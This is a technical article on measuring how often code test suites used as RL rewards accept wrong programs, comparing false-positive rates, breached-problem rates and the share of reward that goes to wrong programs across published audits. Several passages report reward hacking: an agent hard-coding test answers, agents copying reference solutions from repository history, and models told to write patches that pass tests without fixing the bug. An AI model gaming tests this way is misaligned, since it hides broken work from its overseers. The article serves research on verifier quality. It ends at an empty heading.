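# Metrics and sampling design for estimating how often code tests accept wrong programs

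## Test suites as rewards and the four outcomes of a check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task is to write a program, the score usually comes from a test suite, which is a list of inputs, each paired with the output a correct program should give. A program earns a reward only if it passes every test. A short list of tests cannot cover everything a program might do, so some wrong programs pass and earn the same reward as correct ones.

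Researchers usually report how often tests accept wrong programs as a "false-positive rate". But several different quantities go by that name, and on the same data one can be several times as large as another. Telling them apart requires consistent definitions, starting with how a coding task is turned into a numerical score.

### From a coding task to a reward

During training, the model receives a problem statement, such as a request for a function that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but normally not the tests that determine its reward. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, and here we can treat it as a source of programs. Its output is partly random, so the same statement yields different programs on different tries. A rollout is one program from the policy during training. The verifier is the automatic check that determines whether a rollout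 earns reward. Here it is a test suite, which accepts or rejects each program.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) defines the standard reward as 1 if the program gives the expected output on every test in the suite and 0 otherwise. This formula assumes an ideal suite, and real suites fall short of that. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a teaching version in a few lines of Python. It puts the program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if they fail or the run exceeds a time limit (three seconds by default), so a correct program that runs too slowly gets 0.0.

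Large training runs work on the same principle. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) scored answers to programming-competition problems by running them against predefined test cases. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that the model being trained tends to exploit them during large-scale training. Its earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checks, including test cases, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That may be fair in comparison with a learned judge, but a suite with a missing test still accepts wrong programs that only that test would catch, even if nothing is trying to manipulate it.

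Training tasks also come from real software projects, where the gap is easier to see. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a training collection in which each task pairs a snapshot of a code repository and a bug report with the tests that came with the original developers' fix. A patch earns reward 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. Collections like this one admit a task after checking only that the developers' fix passes and the unfixed code fails. These checks establish that the reward is attainable, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but not that every correct fix earns it or that only correct fixes do.

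### A wrong program that passes

The list-of-common-elements task above comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a solution that ChatGPT wrote for it. The function correctly finds and sorts the common elements, but its return statement then converts the sorted list to a set, and Python sets do not preserve order.

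The original tests don't expose the bug because their answers are short runs of small numbers, such as [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], which happen to come out of a set in increasing order. Liu and colleagues added a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The right answer is [1, 6, 8], but the standard Python interpreter puts the 8 first, so the function fails. HumanEval averaged 9.6 tests per problem, and their extended version averages 764.1.

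The bug in this program is the kind of mistake a person makes, not an attempt to cheat, and the suite lacks the one input that exposes it. The same program passes the same weak tests every time the policy writes it, so the mistaken reward does not average out over training as a random scoring error would.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

A reward of 0 or 1 does not yet say how to change the policy. One common method for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the policy writes a group of rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, 8 in the SWE-Gym experiments), and the verifier gives each one a reward. GRPO then compares every rollout with the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and r stands for all the rewards in the group, the advantage of rollout i is

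Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break the loop into the same four steps: sample, score, normalise within the group, update.

With pass-or-fail rewards, if the verifier accepts two rollouts in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted program then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight, that program gets about +2.65. If it accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. The textbook *Reinforcement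 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

The formula has no term for correctness, so a wrong program that the verifier accepts gets the same advantage as a correct one in the same group. If it is the only accepted program in a group of eight, it gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

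In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026; not the Zhang who led the SWE-Gym audit) trained three small models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and compared the rewards with the verdicts of a much larger suite. In the main model's runs, 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program had none that also passed the larger suite. All the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that the larger suite rejected.

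### Four outcomes, and who decides what is correct

A program is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Verifier accepts (reward 1) | Verifier rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | True positive | False negative |
| **Wrong program** | False positive | True negative |

False negatives can be common too. In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues judged the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. One task was to add a deprecation warning. The bug report didn't give the wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. In one GRPO group, all eight rollouts added the warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed on that test alone, so the update favoured matching the wording over fixing the issue.

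The training run records the information needed for the table's columns but not for its rows, which depend on whether each program is correct. Measuring a verifier therefore requires a second, stricter judgement, called the reference verdict, to serve as the truth. It may come from a larger test suite, an online judge (the automatic grader of a programming-competition site), or people reading the code. Liu and colleagues used their extended tests. Zhang and colleagues counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models both labelled it incorrect and a script then demonstrated the fault.

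A reference verdict can be mistaken. Zhang gives the example of an MBPP problem that asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The larger suite took its expected answers from a stored solution with a bug, which returns 0 for the string "Aaa" when the answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests for this problem, 48 expect a wrong answer. A correct program that passes the original tests then fails the larger suite, and a mechanical count records it as a false positive. Any measured rate therefore depends on the reference used to judge programs, and two studies with different references may disagree about the same program.

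### Exposure, exploits and harm

Exposure is the share of training reward that goes to wrong programs. People often want to estimate it before training, in which case it is the share that would go to them. Exposure depends on the policy as well as the test suite. A suite may accept many kinds of wrong programs, but these receive no reward if the policy never writes them. A suite that accepts only a few kinds can still give them a lot of reward if those are the ones the policy tends to write.

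Exposure is often discussed with two other ideas, and it should be kept distinct from both. One is cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the passing attempts of coding agents into legitimate passes, unearned passes, and violations. A violation requires evidence of a mechanism for getting round the task, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. Without such evidence, an attempt that wrongly passes a weak verifier is unearned, not a violation. The sorting takes judgement. When two of the paper's authors independently labelled 39 attempts, they agreed on the label for 31.

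The ChatGPT function above is an honest mistake. Most of the false positives in Zhang's training runs apparently are too, since a scan found no signs of deliberate hacking and the wrong programs looked like ordinary attempts. A deliberate exploit does not always produce a false positive. Luo and colleagues found that many violations relied on reference solutions left in a repository's version history, and a program that copies a correct solution is correct. Exploits can also fail. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for such exploits, recorded a coding agent that tried to hard-code the test answers but covered only some of them and failed the visible tests. In another case, the same agent passed both the visible and the held-out tests with a shortcut that was not a general solution, because the test cases were poorly spread. Every program that passes gets the same reward, so separating honest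 mistakes from exploits requires examining how the programs were produced, not just counting how many were accepted and rejected.

The other idea is harm to the model, meaning how training on mistaken rewards affects the programs it writes afterwards. Exposure can be substantial even when measured harm is close to zero. Zhang ran the same training twice, once with rewards from the original MBPP tests and once with rewards from the larger suite. In the main model's runs, the weaker original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the two versions ended 0.20 points apart on problems outside the training set. Zhang writes that an audit before training can locate "exposure, not final damage". The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the training runs were short, so the result is little evidence about large models.

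Zhang and colleagues also found no detectable change in held-out scores after adding tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives. But the benchmarks behind those scores also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches might not have scored higher. Results vary widely across the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, from no visible loss to complete collapse. The worst results occurred where the policy could learn to trigger the verifier's mistake.

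### Four problems as a running example

A small invented data set makes the later definitions easier to compare. One policy writes 100 rollouts for each of four problems, and a reference verdict, assumed to be perfect, labels each one correct or wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, the verifier accepts every correct program, so there are no false negatives.

| Problem | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Rollouts |
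|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 12 | 84 | 100 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

Problem A is easy for this policy, and C is almost too hard for it. A and B each have five false positives, but A has only 10 wrong programs while B has 50. On C, the suite rejects 84 of the 96 wrong programs, yet most of the programs that earn reward are wrong. D has no false positives among its 40 wrong programs. Whether A, B or C has the worst tests depends on what the number of false positives is divided by, so different metrics rank the four problems differently.

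## Rates per wrong program and rates per problem

The usual false-positive rate divides by the number of wrong programs. Count the programs that the reference verdict calls wrong, then find the share of them that the verifier accepts:

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

TNR = true negatives / (false positives + true negatives) = 1 − FPR

Correct programs appear in neither formula. On problem A of the running example, 5 of the 10 wrong programs pass, so the FPR is 50%. It is 10% on B (5 of 50), 12.5% on C (12 of 96) and 0% on D (0 of 40). By this measure, A has the weakest tests, even though the policy rarely writes a wrong program there.

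The other common choice is to divide by the number of problems. A problem is breached if the verifier accepts at least one wrong program from a stated number of attempts, and the breached-problem rate is the share of breached problems. With 100 attempts each, A, B and C are breached and D is not, so the rate is 75%. For the same 400 programs, pooling the wrong programs from all four problems gives an FPR of 11%, and averaging the four separate rates gives 18%.

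### Measuring the FPR with human submissions

Measuring an FPR requires programs known to be wrong. Programming-contest sites have millions of them, because contestants often submit faulty programs and the site's judge labels each one. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these submissions to check the tests in CodeContests, a large training collection of contest problems. Contest sites mostly keep their tests private, so CodeContests includes many tests generated by altering existing inputs. Wang and colleagues wrote replacement tests with two language-model agents. One agent writes a program that generates inputs, and the other writes a program that checks whether each input obeys the limits in the problem statement.

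They then treated each test suite as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and incorrect. For every problem they sampled 100 submissions labelled correct and 100 labelled incorrect, or as many as existed, and kept the problems with at least 10 of each. That left 10,166 problems and 1.72 million submissions, about 169 per problem. Running them all took more than 300 million program executions. The minimum of 10 is low for judging a single problem, because with only 10 incorrect programs, accepting one more or one fewer changes the measured FPR by 10 percentage points.

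The results show why an FPR should be reported with a TPR. In the original CodeContests, more than 4,000 problems had a TNR of at least 90% and a TPR of at most 10%, which means their tests rejected nearly all programs, right or wrong. Judged by FPR alone, these suites would be among the best in the collection, but a policy could hardly ever earn a reward from them. Wang and colleagues found two main causes. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million original tests met their problem's own rules, and the collection had no way to grade problems with several valid answers.

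With the new tests, which averaged 98 per problem, almost twice as many problems cleared a given threshold on both TPR and TNR as with the original tests, which averaged 101. With only 25 new tests per problem, over 80% more problems cleared it than with the original tests.

Wang and colleagues report these results as distributions over problems, without an average TNR. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives averages for 2,000 of the collection's problems, half of which need a custom program to grade the answers.

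| Tests | TNR, ordinary grading | TNR, custom grading | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 76.33% | 77.69% | 22–24% |
| CodeContests+ | 85.72% | 84.04% | 14–16% |
| CodeContests+ with targeted tests added | 96.31% | 96.05% | about 4% |

An agent produces the targeted tests by reading a wrong program that the existing tests accept and searching for a legal input that makes the program fail.

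An average like this depends on how it was measured as well as on the tests. For HardTests, another collection of generated tests, *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports a TNR of 89.17% (an FPR of about 11%). Shi and colleagues measured TNRs of 79.25% and 75.37% for the same collection on their two sets of problems, so their FPR is about twice as high. The TPRs also differ, at 68.06% in the first study and 98.33% and 86.56% in the second. Shi and colleagues first removed tests with illegal inputs, which can fail correct and wrong programs alike and so inflate the TNR. That may explain part of the gap, and differences in grading or in the sampled programs may explain the rest.

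### What a TNR of 100% leaves open

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of 456 problems from major programming competitions, sets the strictest standard of this kind. It collected over 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones for each problem, and required the tests to classify every one correctly. Generated tests alone did not meet this requirement, so *AetherCode* recruited 67 experienced competitors to write further tests aimed at the collected incorrect solutions. The finished suites have a TPR and a TNR of 100% on the collection.

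A test suite that rejects all 20 wrong programs in a sample may still accept a meaningful share of others. If a suite accepts 5% of the wrong programs that people might submit, it has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of rejecting 20 chosen at random. With 50 programs the chance falls to 8%, but a suite that accepts 1% would still have a 61% chance of rejecting them all. *AetherCode* acknowledges this problem for pools of fewer than 50 incorrect solutions. As a further safeguard, a team of competition medallists with experience of setting problems reviewed all the tests by hand.

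Those calculations also assume that the wrong programs are new to the people writing the tests. AetherCode's experts wrote tests specifically to make the collected programs fail, so a TNR of 100% on that collection was their goal, and an independent measurement would need wrong programs they had never seen. The same caution applies to the 96% in the table above, because the pool used to measure it appears to include programs that the targeted tests were written to break. The policy in training may also make different mistakes from human contestants, and those would be missing from a pool of human submissions.

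### How the breached-problem rate grows with attempts

The breached-problem rate has a different weakness, which is that it rises with the number of attempts even when the tests stay the same. Suppose each wrong program has the same chance f of passing, independently of the others. One wrong program fails with probability 1 − f, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So the chance that at least one passes is

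P(breached) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1%, this gives:

| Wrong programs tried (n) | Chance that the problem is breached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

If one auditor tries one wrong program per problem and another tries 100, they would thus report per-problem rates of 1% and 63% for equally good tests. The FPR is 1% in both cases. Trying more programs makes the FPR estimate more precise but does not raise it.

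Often n counts all attempts, including correct ones. Then f must be the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, which in the running example is 5% on A, 5% on B, 12% on C and 0% on D. One attempt per problem would breach 5.5% of the problems on average, and ten would breach 38%. The hundred in the example breached 75%. More attempts would raise this share only if D's tests have a gap that all 40 of its wrong programs missed.

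D illustrates a general limit of the formula. Real problems differ in f, and on some of them the tests accept almost no wrong programs, so the breached-problem rate climbs more slowly with n than the formula predicts from an average f. Attempts are also rarely independent, since a model often repeats the same mistake. The formula alone therefore cannot convert a rate measured at one n to a rate at another, which requires data on how the false positives are spread over the problems.

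The value of f also depends on who writes the programs. A model instructed to find a gap in the tests, and perhaps shown the tests, will find one more often than a model trying to solve the problem, which will only occasionally do so by accident. Breached-problem rates are comparable only when the number of attempts and the effort put into finding gaps are the same.

### Accepted programs on contest sites

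The best-known figure of this type comes from Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge* (not the Liu who extended HumanEval). They ran newly generated tests on 541,552 solutions that had passed the contest site's own tests for 939 problems, and found false positives on 43.4% of the problems.

"Who Judges the Judge" reports 3,440 wrong programs, which is 0.64% of the accepted solutions it examined. At least one wrong program was accepted for 43.4% of the problems. The rate per problem is 68 times the rate per solution because each problem had about 577 accepted solutions on average, which gave even a rare error many chances to turn up.

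The 0.64% is not an FPR, though it is easy to mistake for one. Its denominator contains only accepted programs. To get an FPR one would also need the number of wrong programs that the site had rejected, and the study did not start from those. (The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Codehacks* (2025), a dataset of tests that broke contest submissions, describes the wrongly accepted programs of the 2023 study as "false negative" submissions.)

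The usual measures of test quality would not have revealed most of these gaps either. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, was 100% for 88.2% of the false positives. Tests can execute every line of a faulty program without including an input that makes it produce a wrong output.

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the same two rates with a stronger search. They gave a coding agent each problem's statement and one correct solution, and had it write demanding tests without seeing the submissions. They ran these tests on 20,375 accepted submissions to 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. The tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9% of the submissions) across 74 problems (70% of the problems). Combining the findings of five such agents raised the total to 906 wrong programs (4.4%).

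The breached-problem rate is higher here than in 2023, although this audit examined only about 192 submissions per problem. The stronger search is a likely reason, but the two studies sampled different problems, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase it caused. Each percentage is a minimum, since neither study could count wrong programs that its own tests missed.

### Detection rate and verifier accuracy

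Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, report both a per-program rate and a per-problem rate, under other names. Their detection rate is the probability that a test suite catches the error in a given wrong program. Its average over many wrong programs is the TNR. Their verifier accuracy is 1 for a problem if the tests reject every known wrong program for that problem, and 0 otherwise. Its average over problems is 1 minus the breached-problem rate, with the known wrong programs as the attempts.

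Ma and colleagues propose a method called SAGA, in which a language model studies correct and incorrect human submissions and writes scripts that generate test inputs. They compared it with other methods on 270 recent contest problems, for which they had an average of 41 wrong human submissions each. These are some of the results with 50 tests per problem:

| Test-writing method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy | Implied FPR | Implied breached-problem rate |
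|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 81.07% | 16.72% | 18.9% | 83.3% |
| SAGA with a small model | 79.78% | 22.96% | 20.2% | 77.0% |
| SAGA with the main model | 90.62% | 32.58% | 9.4% | 67.4% |

The best of the three suites rejects nine in ten wrong programs, but it accepts at least one on two-thirds of the problems. The choice of rate can also reverse a ranking, as in the first two rows. Random inputs reject slightly more of the wrong programs than SAGA does with a small model, but they reject every known wrong program on fewer problems.

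The two rates can also improve by different amounts. Ma and colleagues compared their tests with those of the benchmark LiveCodeBench on 101 shared problems, using 40 tests per problem. Their tests lowered the FPR from 21.2% to 6.6%, a cut of more than two-thirds, but lowered the breached-problem rate only from 80.4% to 69.6%. The breached-problem rate fell less because a problem counts as breached until the tests catch every one of its known wrong programs.

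Verifier accuracy also depends on how many wrong programs the researchers collected. Adding another wrong program to the pool can lower a problem's score from 1 to 0 but never raise it from 0 to 1. The formal definition refers to all incorrect solutions, which nobody can collect in full, so any measured value applies only to the ones collected.

In all three datasets, the false positives cluster on some problems. The table below compares the observed breached-problem rate with 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the rate expected if every program on every problem had the same chance f of being a false positive.

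| Study | False positives as a share of the programs examined | Programs per problem | Breached if evenly spread | Breached as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Judges the Judge* | 0.64% of accepted programs | 577 | 97% | 43% |
| Xie and colleagues | 2.9% of accepted programs | 192 | over 99% | 70% |
| Ma and colleagues, SAGA with the main model | 9.4% of wrong programs | 41 | 98% | 67% |

The work of repairing a collection is more concentrated than one would expect from the per-program rate, which makes repair easier. For the same reason, the per-program rate is a poor guide to any single problem.

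### Breach rates under deliberate attack

An auditor can also have a model write wrong programs on purpose. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real Python projects. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the failing tests that a fix has to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and instructed it to propose up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue.

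At least one patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, and the first version of the paper (June 2026) reported this as a rate of 28.6%. On three of those tasks, however, the only passing patches were the developers' fix or a trivial rewording of it. The revised version (November 2026) compares each passing patch's behavior with that of the developers' fix and excludes those three tasks, which lowers the rate to 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

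Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same tasks and the same tests.

| Attack | Tasks breached, of 49 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, one run | 11 | 22.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without sight of the developers' fix, average of three runs | 14, 18 and 15 | 32.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 with part of the fix shown, average of three runs | 28, 29 and 28 | 57.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 with part of the fix shown, breached in any of three runs | 35 | 71.4% |

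The tests were the same from the first row to the last. A better attacker more than doubled the rate, and counting every task breached in any of its three runs added another 14 points. If each run had breached an independent random 57.8% of the tasks, the three together would have breached about 92%. They breached 71% because the runs largely breached the same tasks. Rajan concludes that such a rate depends on both the tests and the attacker, and that auditors should name the attacker and repeat the run.

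The definition of a wrong patch affects the breached-problem rate about as much as the attacker does. These figures count a patch as wrong if it behaves differently from the developers' fix on any input that Rajan's check tried, and some such patches may be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers Sonnet 4's rate from 22.4% to 8.2% and Sonnet 5.5's average from 57.8% to 21.8%. The same 49 test suites can therefore have a breached-problem rate anywhere from 8% to 71%.

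Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training. Of the 20 tasks sampled, 16 gave a usable result, and between 2 and 4 of those were breached (12.5% to 25%). The count is uncertain because, on two tasks, the passing patches had the same declared strategy as the real fix. Rajan could not check how those patches behaved because he had not kept the full files.

Rajan applied a stricter standard to newer benchmarks, counting an attack only if the passing patch failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Sonnet 5.5 got two attempts per task, one without seeing the tests and one with access to them. Its attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it, and on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE.

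Rajan also examined patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, where models are trying to solve the tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models, a series of checks by other models confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The true share may be higher, because the checks left other suspicious patches unresolved. The breached-problem rate of 8.0% under attack is instead a share of problems, counting those for which the attack found a wrong patch that passes.

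### Choosing between the two rates

The FPR is the better rate for comparing two test suites. If both are run on the same wrong programs, the one with the lower FPR catches more of them, and the comparison doesn't depend on how many programs there are. The FPR is also needed to calculate how much reward will go to wrong programs, but it isn't enough by itself because that amount also depends on the policy.

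The breached-problem rate is more useful for deciding which problems to fix. A single wrong program that passes proves that a test is missing and usually shows what that test should check. No number of rejected wrong programs can prove that a suite is complete. Someone with time to repair or drop 50 problems needs the list of breached problems behind the rate more than an average over the collection.

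The rate per problem can also roughly indicate which wrong programs a long training run might reward, if n matches the number of rollouts per problem in that run. With groups of 16 rollouts, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, and a 1% chance that a rollout is wrong and accepted, there is a 15% chance that the policy is rewarded for a wrong program on its first visit to a problem. By the tenth visit, the chance that this has happened at least once is 80%, even if the policy has not changed. GRPO makes a rewarded program more likely, so rewarding a wrong program early can raise f on later visits. An audit with three attempts per problem would miss most gaps of this size.

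The breached-problem rate doesn't measure how much of the reward goes to wrong programs. Problems A and C both count as breached, but 5 of the 95 programs that earn reward on A are wrong, compared with 12 of 16 on C.

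## Precision and the share of reward paid to wrong programs

Dividing by the number of accepted programs, as in the 12 of 16 for problem C, gives two more quantities:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

wrong share = false positives / (true positives + false positives) = 1 − precision

The wrong share is the number of wrong programs the tests accept, divided by the number of all accepted programs. The FPR divides the same count by the number of all wrong programs. If the programs are rollouts from the policy in training, the wrong share equals the exposure, which is the share of reward that goes to wrong programs, because every accepted program earns the same reward.

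### From the FPR to the wrong share

Let s be the policy's solve rate, meaning the share of its rollouts that are correct. Out of N rollouts, sN are correct, and the verifier accepts sN × TPR of them. The other (1 − s)N are wrong, and the verifier accepts (1 − s)N × FPR of those. Dividing the wrong accepted programs by all accepted programs cancels N:

wrong share = (1 − s) FPR / [(1 − s) FPR + s TPR]

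This is Bayes' rule. The solve rate is the chance that a program is correct before anyone runs the tests, and precision is the chance once it has passed them. For a suite with an FPR of 10% that accepts every correct program, the formula gives:

| Solve rate (s) | Correct and accepted, per 1,000 rollouts | Wrong and accepted, per 1,000 rollouts | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
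| 50% | 500 | 50 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The FPR is 10% in every row, but the share of reward that goes to wrong programs ranges from 1% to 91%. The two are equal only by coincidence, here at a solve rate a little under 50%.

It can help to write the same result as a ratio:

wrong accepted / correct accepted = [(1 − s) / s] × [FPR / TPR]

The first factor depends on how often the policy writes a correct program, and the second on how well the tests separate its correct programs from its wrong ones. On hard problems the first factor is so large that the tests need an extremely low FPR to compensate. Keeping the wrong share at 5% requires an FPR of about 5% when half of the policy's attempts are correct, but about 0.05% when one in a hundred is.

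False negatives also raise the wrong share, because they remove correct programs from its denominator. If the suite in the table rejected half of the correct programs, the wrong share at a 50% solve rate would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%, with no change in the FPR.

Passing the tests is evidence of correctness only if the TPR is higher than the FPR. *CVeDRL* (2026) derives this condition for automatically generated tests, which can be mistaken. Suppose a test's expected answer is right with probability p, so a correct program passes with probability p. A wrong program fails only if the test reaches its fault, with probability c, and the expected answer is right, so it passes with probability 1 − cp. Passing raises the chance that a program is correct if p > 1 − cp, or p > 1/(1 + c). If the test reaches the fault half the time, its expected answer must be right more than two-thirds of the time.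 Below that threshold, programs that pass are wrong more often than programs picked at random.

Even when passing the tests is good evidence that a program is correct, the program may still be more likely to be wrong than right. In the last row of the table, passing raises the chance of correctness from 1% to only 9%.

### Which test suite to repair

The four problems of the running example rank differently by FPR and by wrong share:

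| Problem | Solve rate | FPR | Wrong among accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 5 of 95 | 5.3% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5 of 55 | 9.1% |
| C | 4% | 12.5% | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| D | 60% | 0% | 0 of 60 | 0% |

Problem A has the highest FPR, and problem C has the highest wrong share. C's FPR is a quarter of A's, but its wrong share is 14 times as high. The policy writes one wrong program for every nine correct ones on A, and 24 wrong programs for every correct one on C. A's tests miss half of the wrong programs but still accept few, because the policy writes so few on that problem.

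GRPO makes the difference larger because it compares rollouts within a group. If the policy writes eight independent rollouts for C, there is a 75% chance that the verifier accepts at least one. In 63% of the groups where it does, every accepted program is wrong, so all the positive advantage goes to wrong programs. That share is 0.2% for B and almost zero for A, where nearly every group contains several correct programs.

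Someone preparing these problems for this policy should therefore start with C, which accounts for 12 of the 22 wrong programs that earn reward. If nobody has time to write better tests, dropping C would lose only 4 of the 204 correct programs that earn reward. Dropping A would remove 5 wrong programs but lose 90 correct ones.

That advice applies only to this policy, though. If a weaker policy solved A just 4% of the time and A's tests still accepted half of its wrong programs, the wrong share on A would be 92%. If the current policy learns to solve C half the time and C's FPR stays at 12.5%, C's wrong share falls to 11% with no change to the tests. For a collection that many models will train on, the FPR is a better guide to which tests are weak.

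Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied a filter of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They checked tests against human submissions and cut 12,275 contest problems to 2,723, partly by removing problems with high false-positive rates. In the running example, such a filter would remove A first and, with a lenient threshold, keep C. That makes sense for a general collection, but this policy would still receive most of its mistaken reward.

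### AlphaCode's "false positive rates"

Published "false-positive rates" often measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. An influential early example is *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a DeepMind system for solving contest problems and introduced the CodeContests collection. The researchers wanted to know how far to trust the tests in CodeContests and in two earlier benchmarks, HumanEval and APPS.

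For each dataset, the researchers had a model with about a billion parameters write many programs per problem. They picked 50 problems at random from those where at least one program passed all the tests. For each of the 50, they read one passing program and judged whether it was correct.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs drawn per problem | Reported "false positive rate" | Wrong or too slow |
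|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

Every program they read had already passed the tests, so the figures are wrong shares, calculated over accepted programs. They are also rough, with 50 programs per row. The corresponding FPRs could be far lower. If one program in a thousand is correct on a problem, a suite that accepts every correct program will have a wrong share of 60% with an FPR of only 0.15%.

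Confusing the two can cause a large error. Someone who treated APPS's 60% as an FPR would predict that a policy with a solve rate of 50% gets 37.5% of its reward from wrong programs. If the FPR were 0.15%, the share would be 0.15%.

The number of programs drawn also affects the result, because it changes which problems count as solved. A problem that the model cannot solve at all counts as solved once a single wrong program passes the tests, and every passing program on it is wrong. Drawing more programs doesn't change the wrong share on any single problem, because each new program has the same chance of being correct or wrong as the ones before it.

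An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A model attempts 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. On the easy problems, 10% of its programs are correct and another 0.1% are wrong but accepted. On the hard problems, it never writes a correct program, and one program in 100,000 is wrong but accepted. An auditor follows AlphaCode's procedure and reads one randomly chosen passing program for each solved problem.

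| Programs drawn per problem | Hard problems counted as solved, of 50 | Wrong share, one program per solved problem | Wrong share, all accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 50.5% | 1.0% |

The tests and the model are the same in all three rows. With a million programs per problem, all the hard problems count as solved, and each has the same weight as an easy problem with about 100,000 passing programs. Only the last column, which counts every accepted program equally, matches the share of reward that goes to wrong programs in a training run that visits all the problems equally often.

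Li and colleagues point out that they drew fewer programs for APPS and HumanEval and that the problems in those datasets are less complex, both of which tend to lower the rate. HumanEval's 30% would probably have been higher with a million programs per problem, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the datasets' tests.

The fall from 62% to 4% in CodeContests has two causes, which the table doesn't separate. Li and colleagues added generated tests, keeping an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. They also dropped problems from the validation and test sets if the problems still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if their tests did not produce at least two different outputs. The 4% comes from the validation set, where problems had on average 190 generated tests each. Training problems had on average 79, and those with weak suites were not dropped.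 So the 4% is weak evidence about the tests that later projects used as training rewards.

The share of wrong programs in the last column of AlphaCode's table depends on whether slow programs count as wrong. In the final CodeContests, 4% of the inspected programs gave wrong answers and another 42% were correct but too slow for the contest's time limit. A contest judge would reject both kinds, so by that standard 46% were wrong.

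### The wrong share under other names

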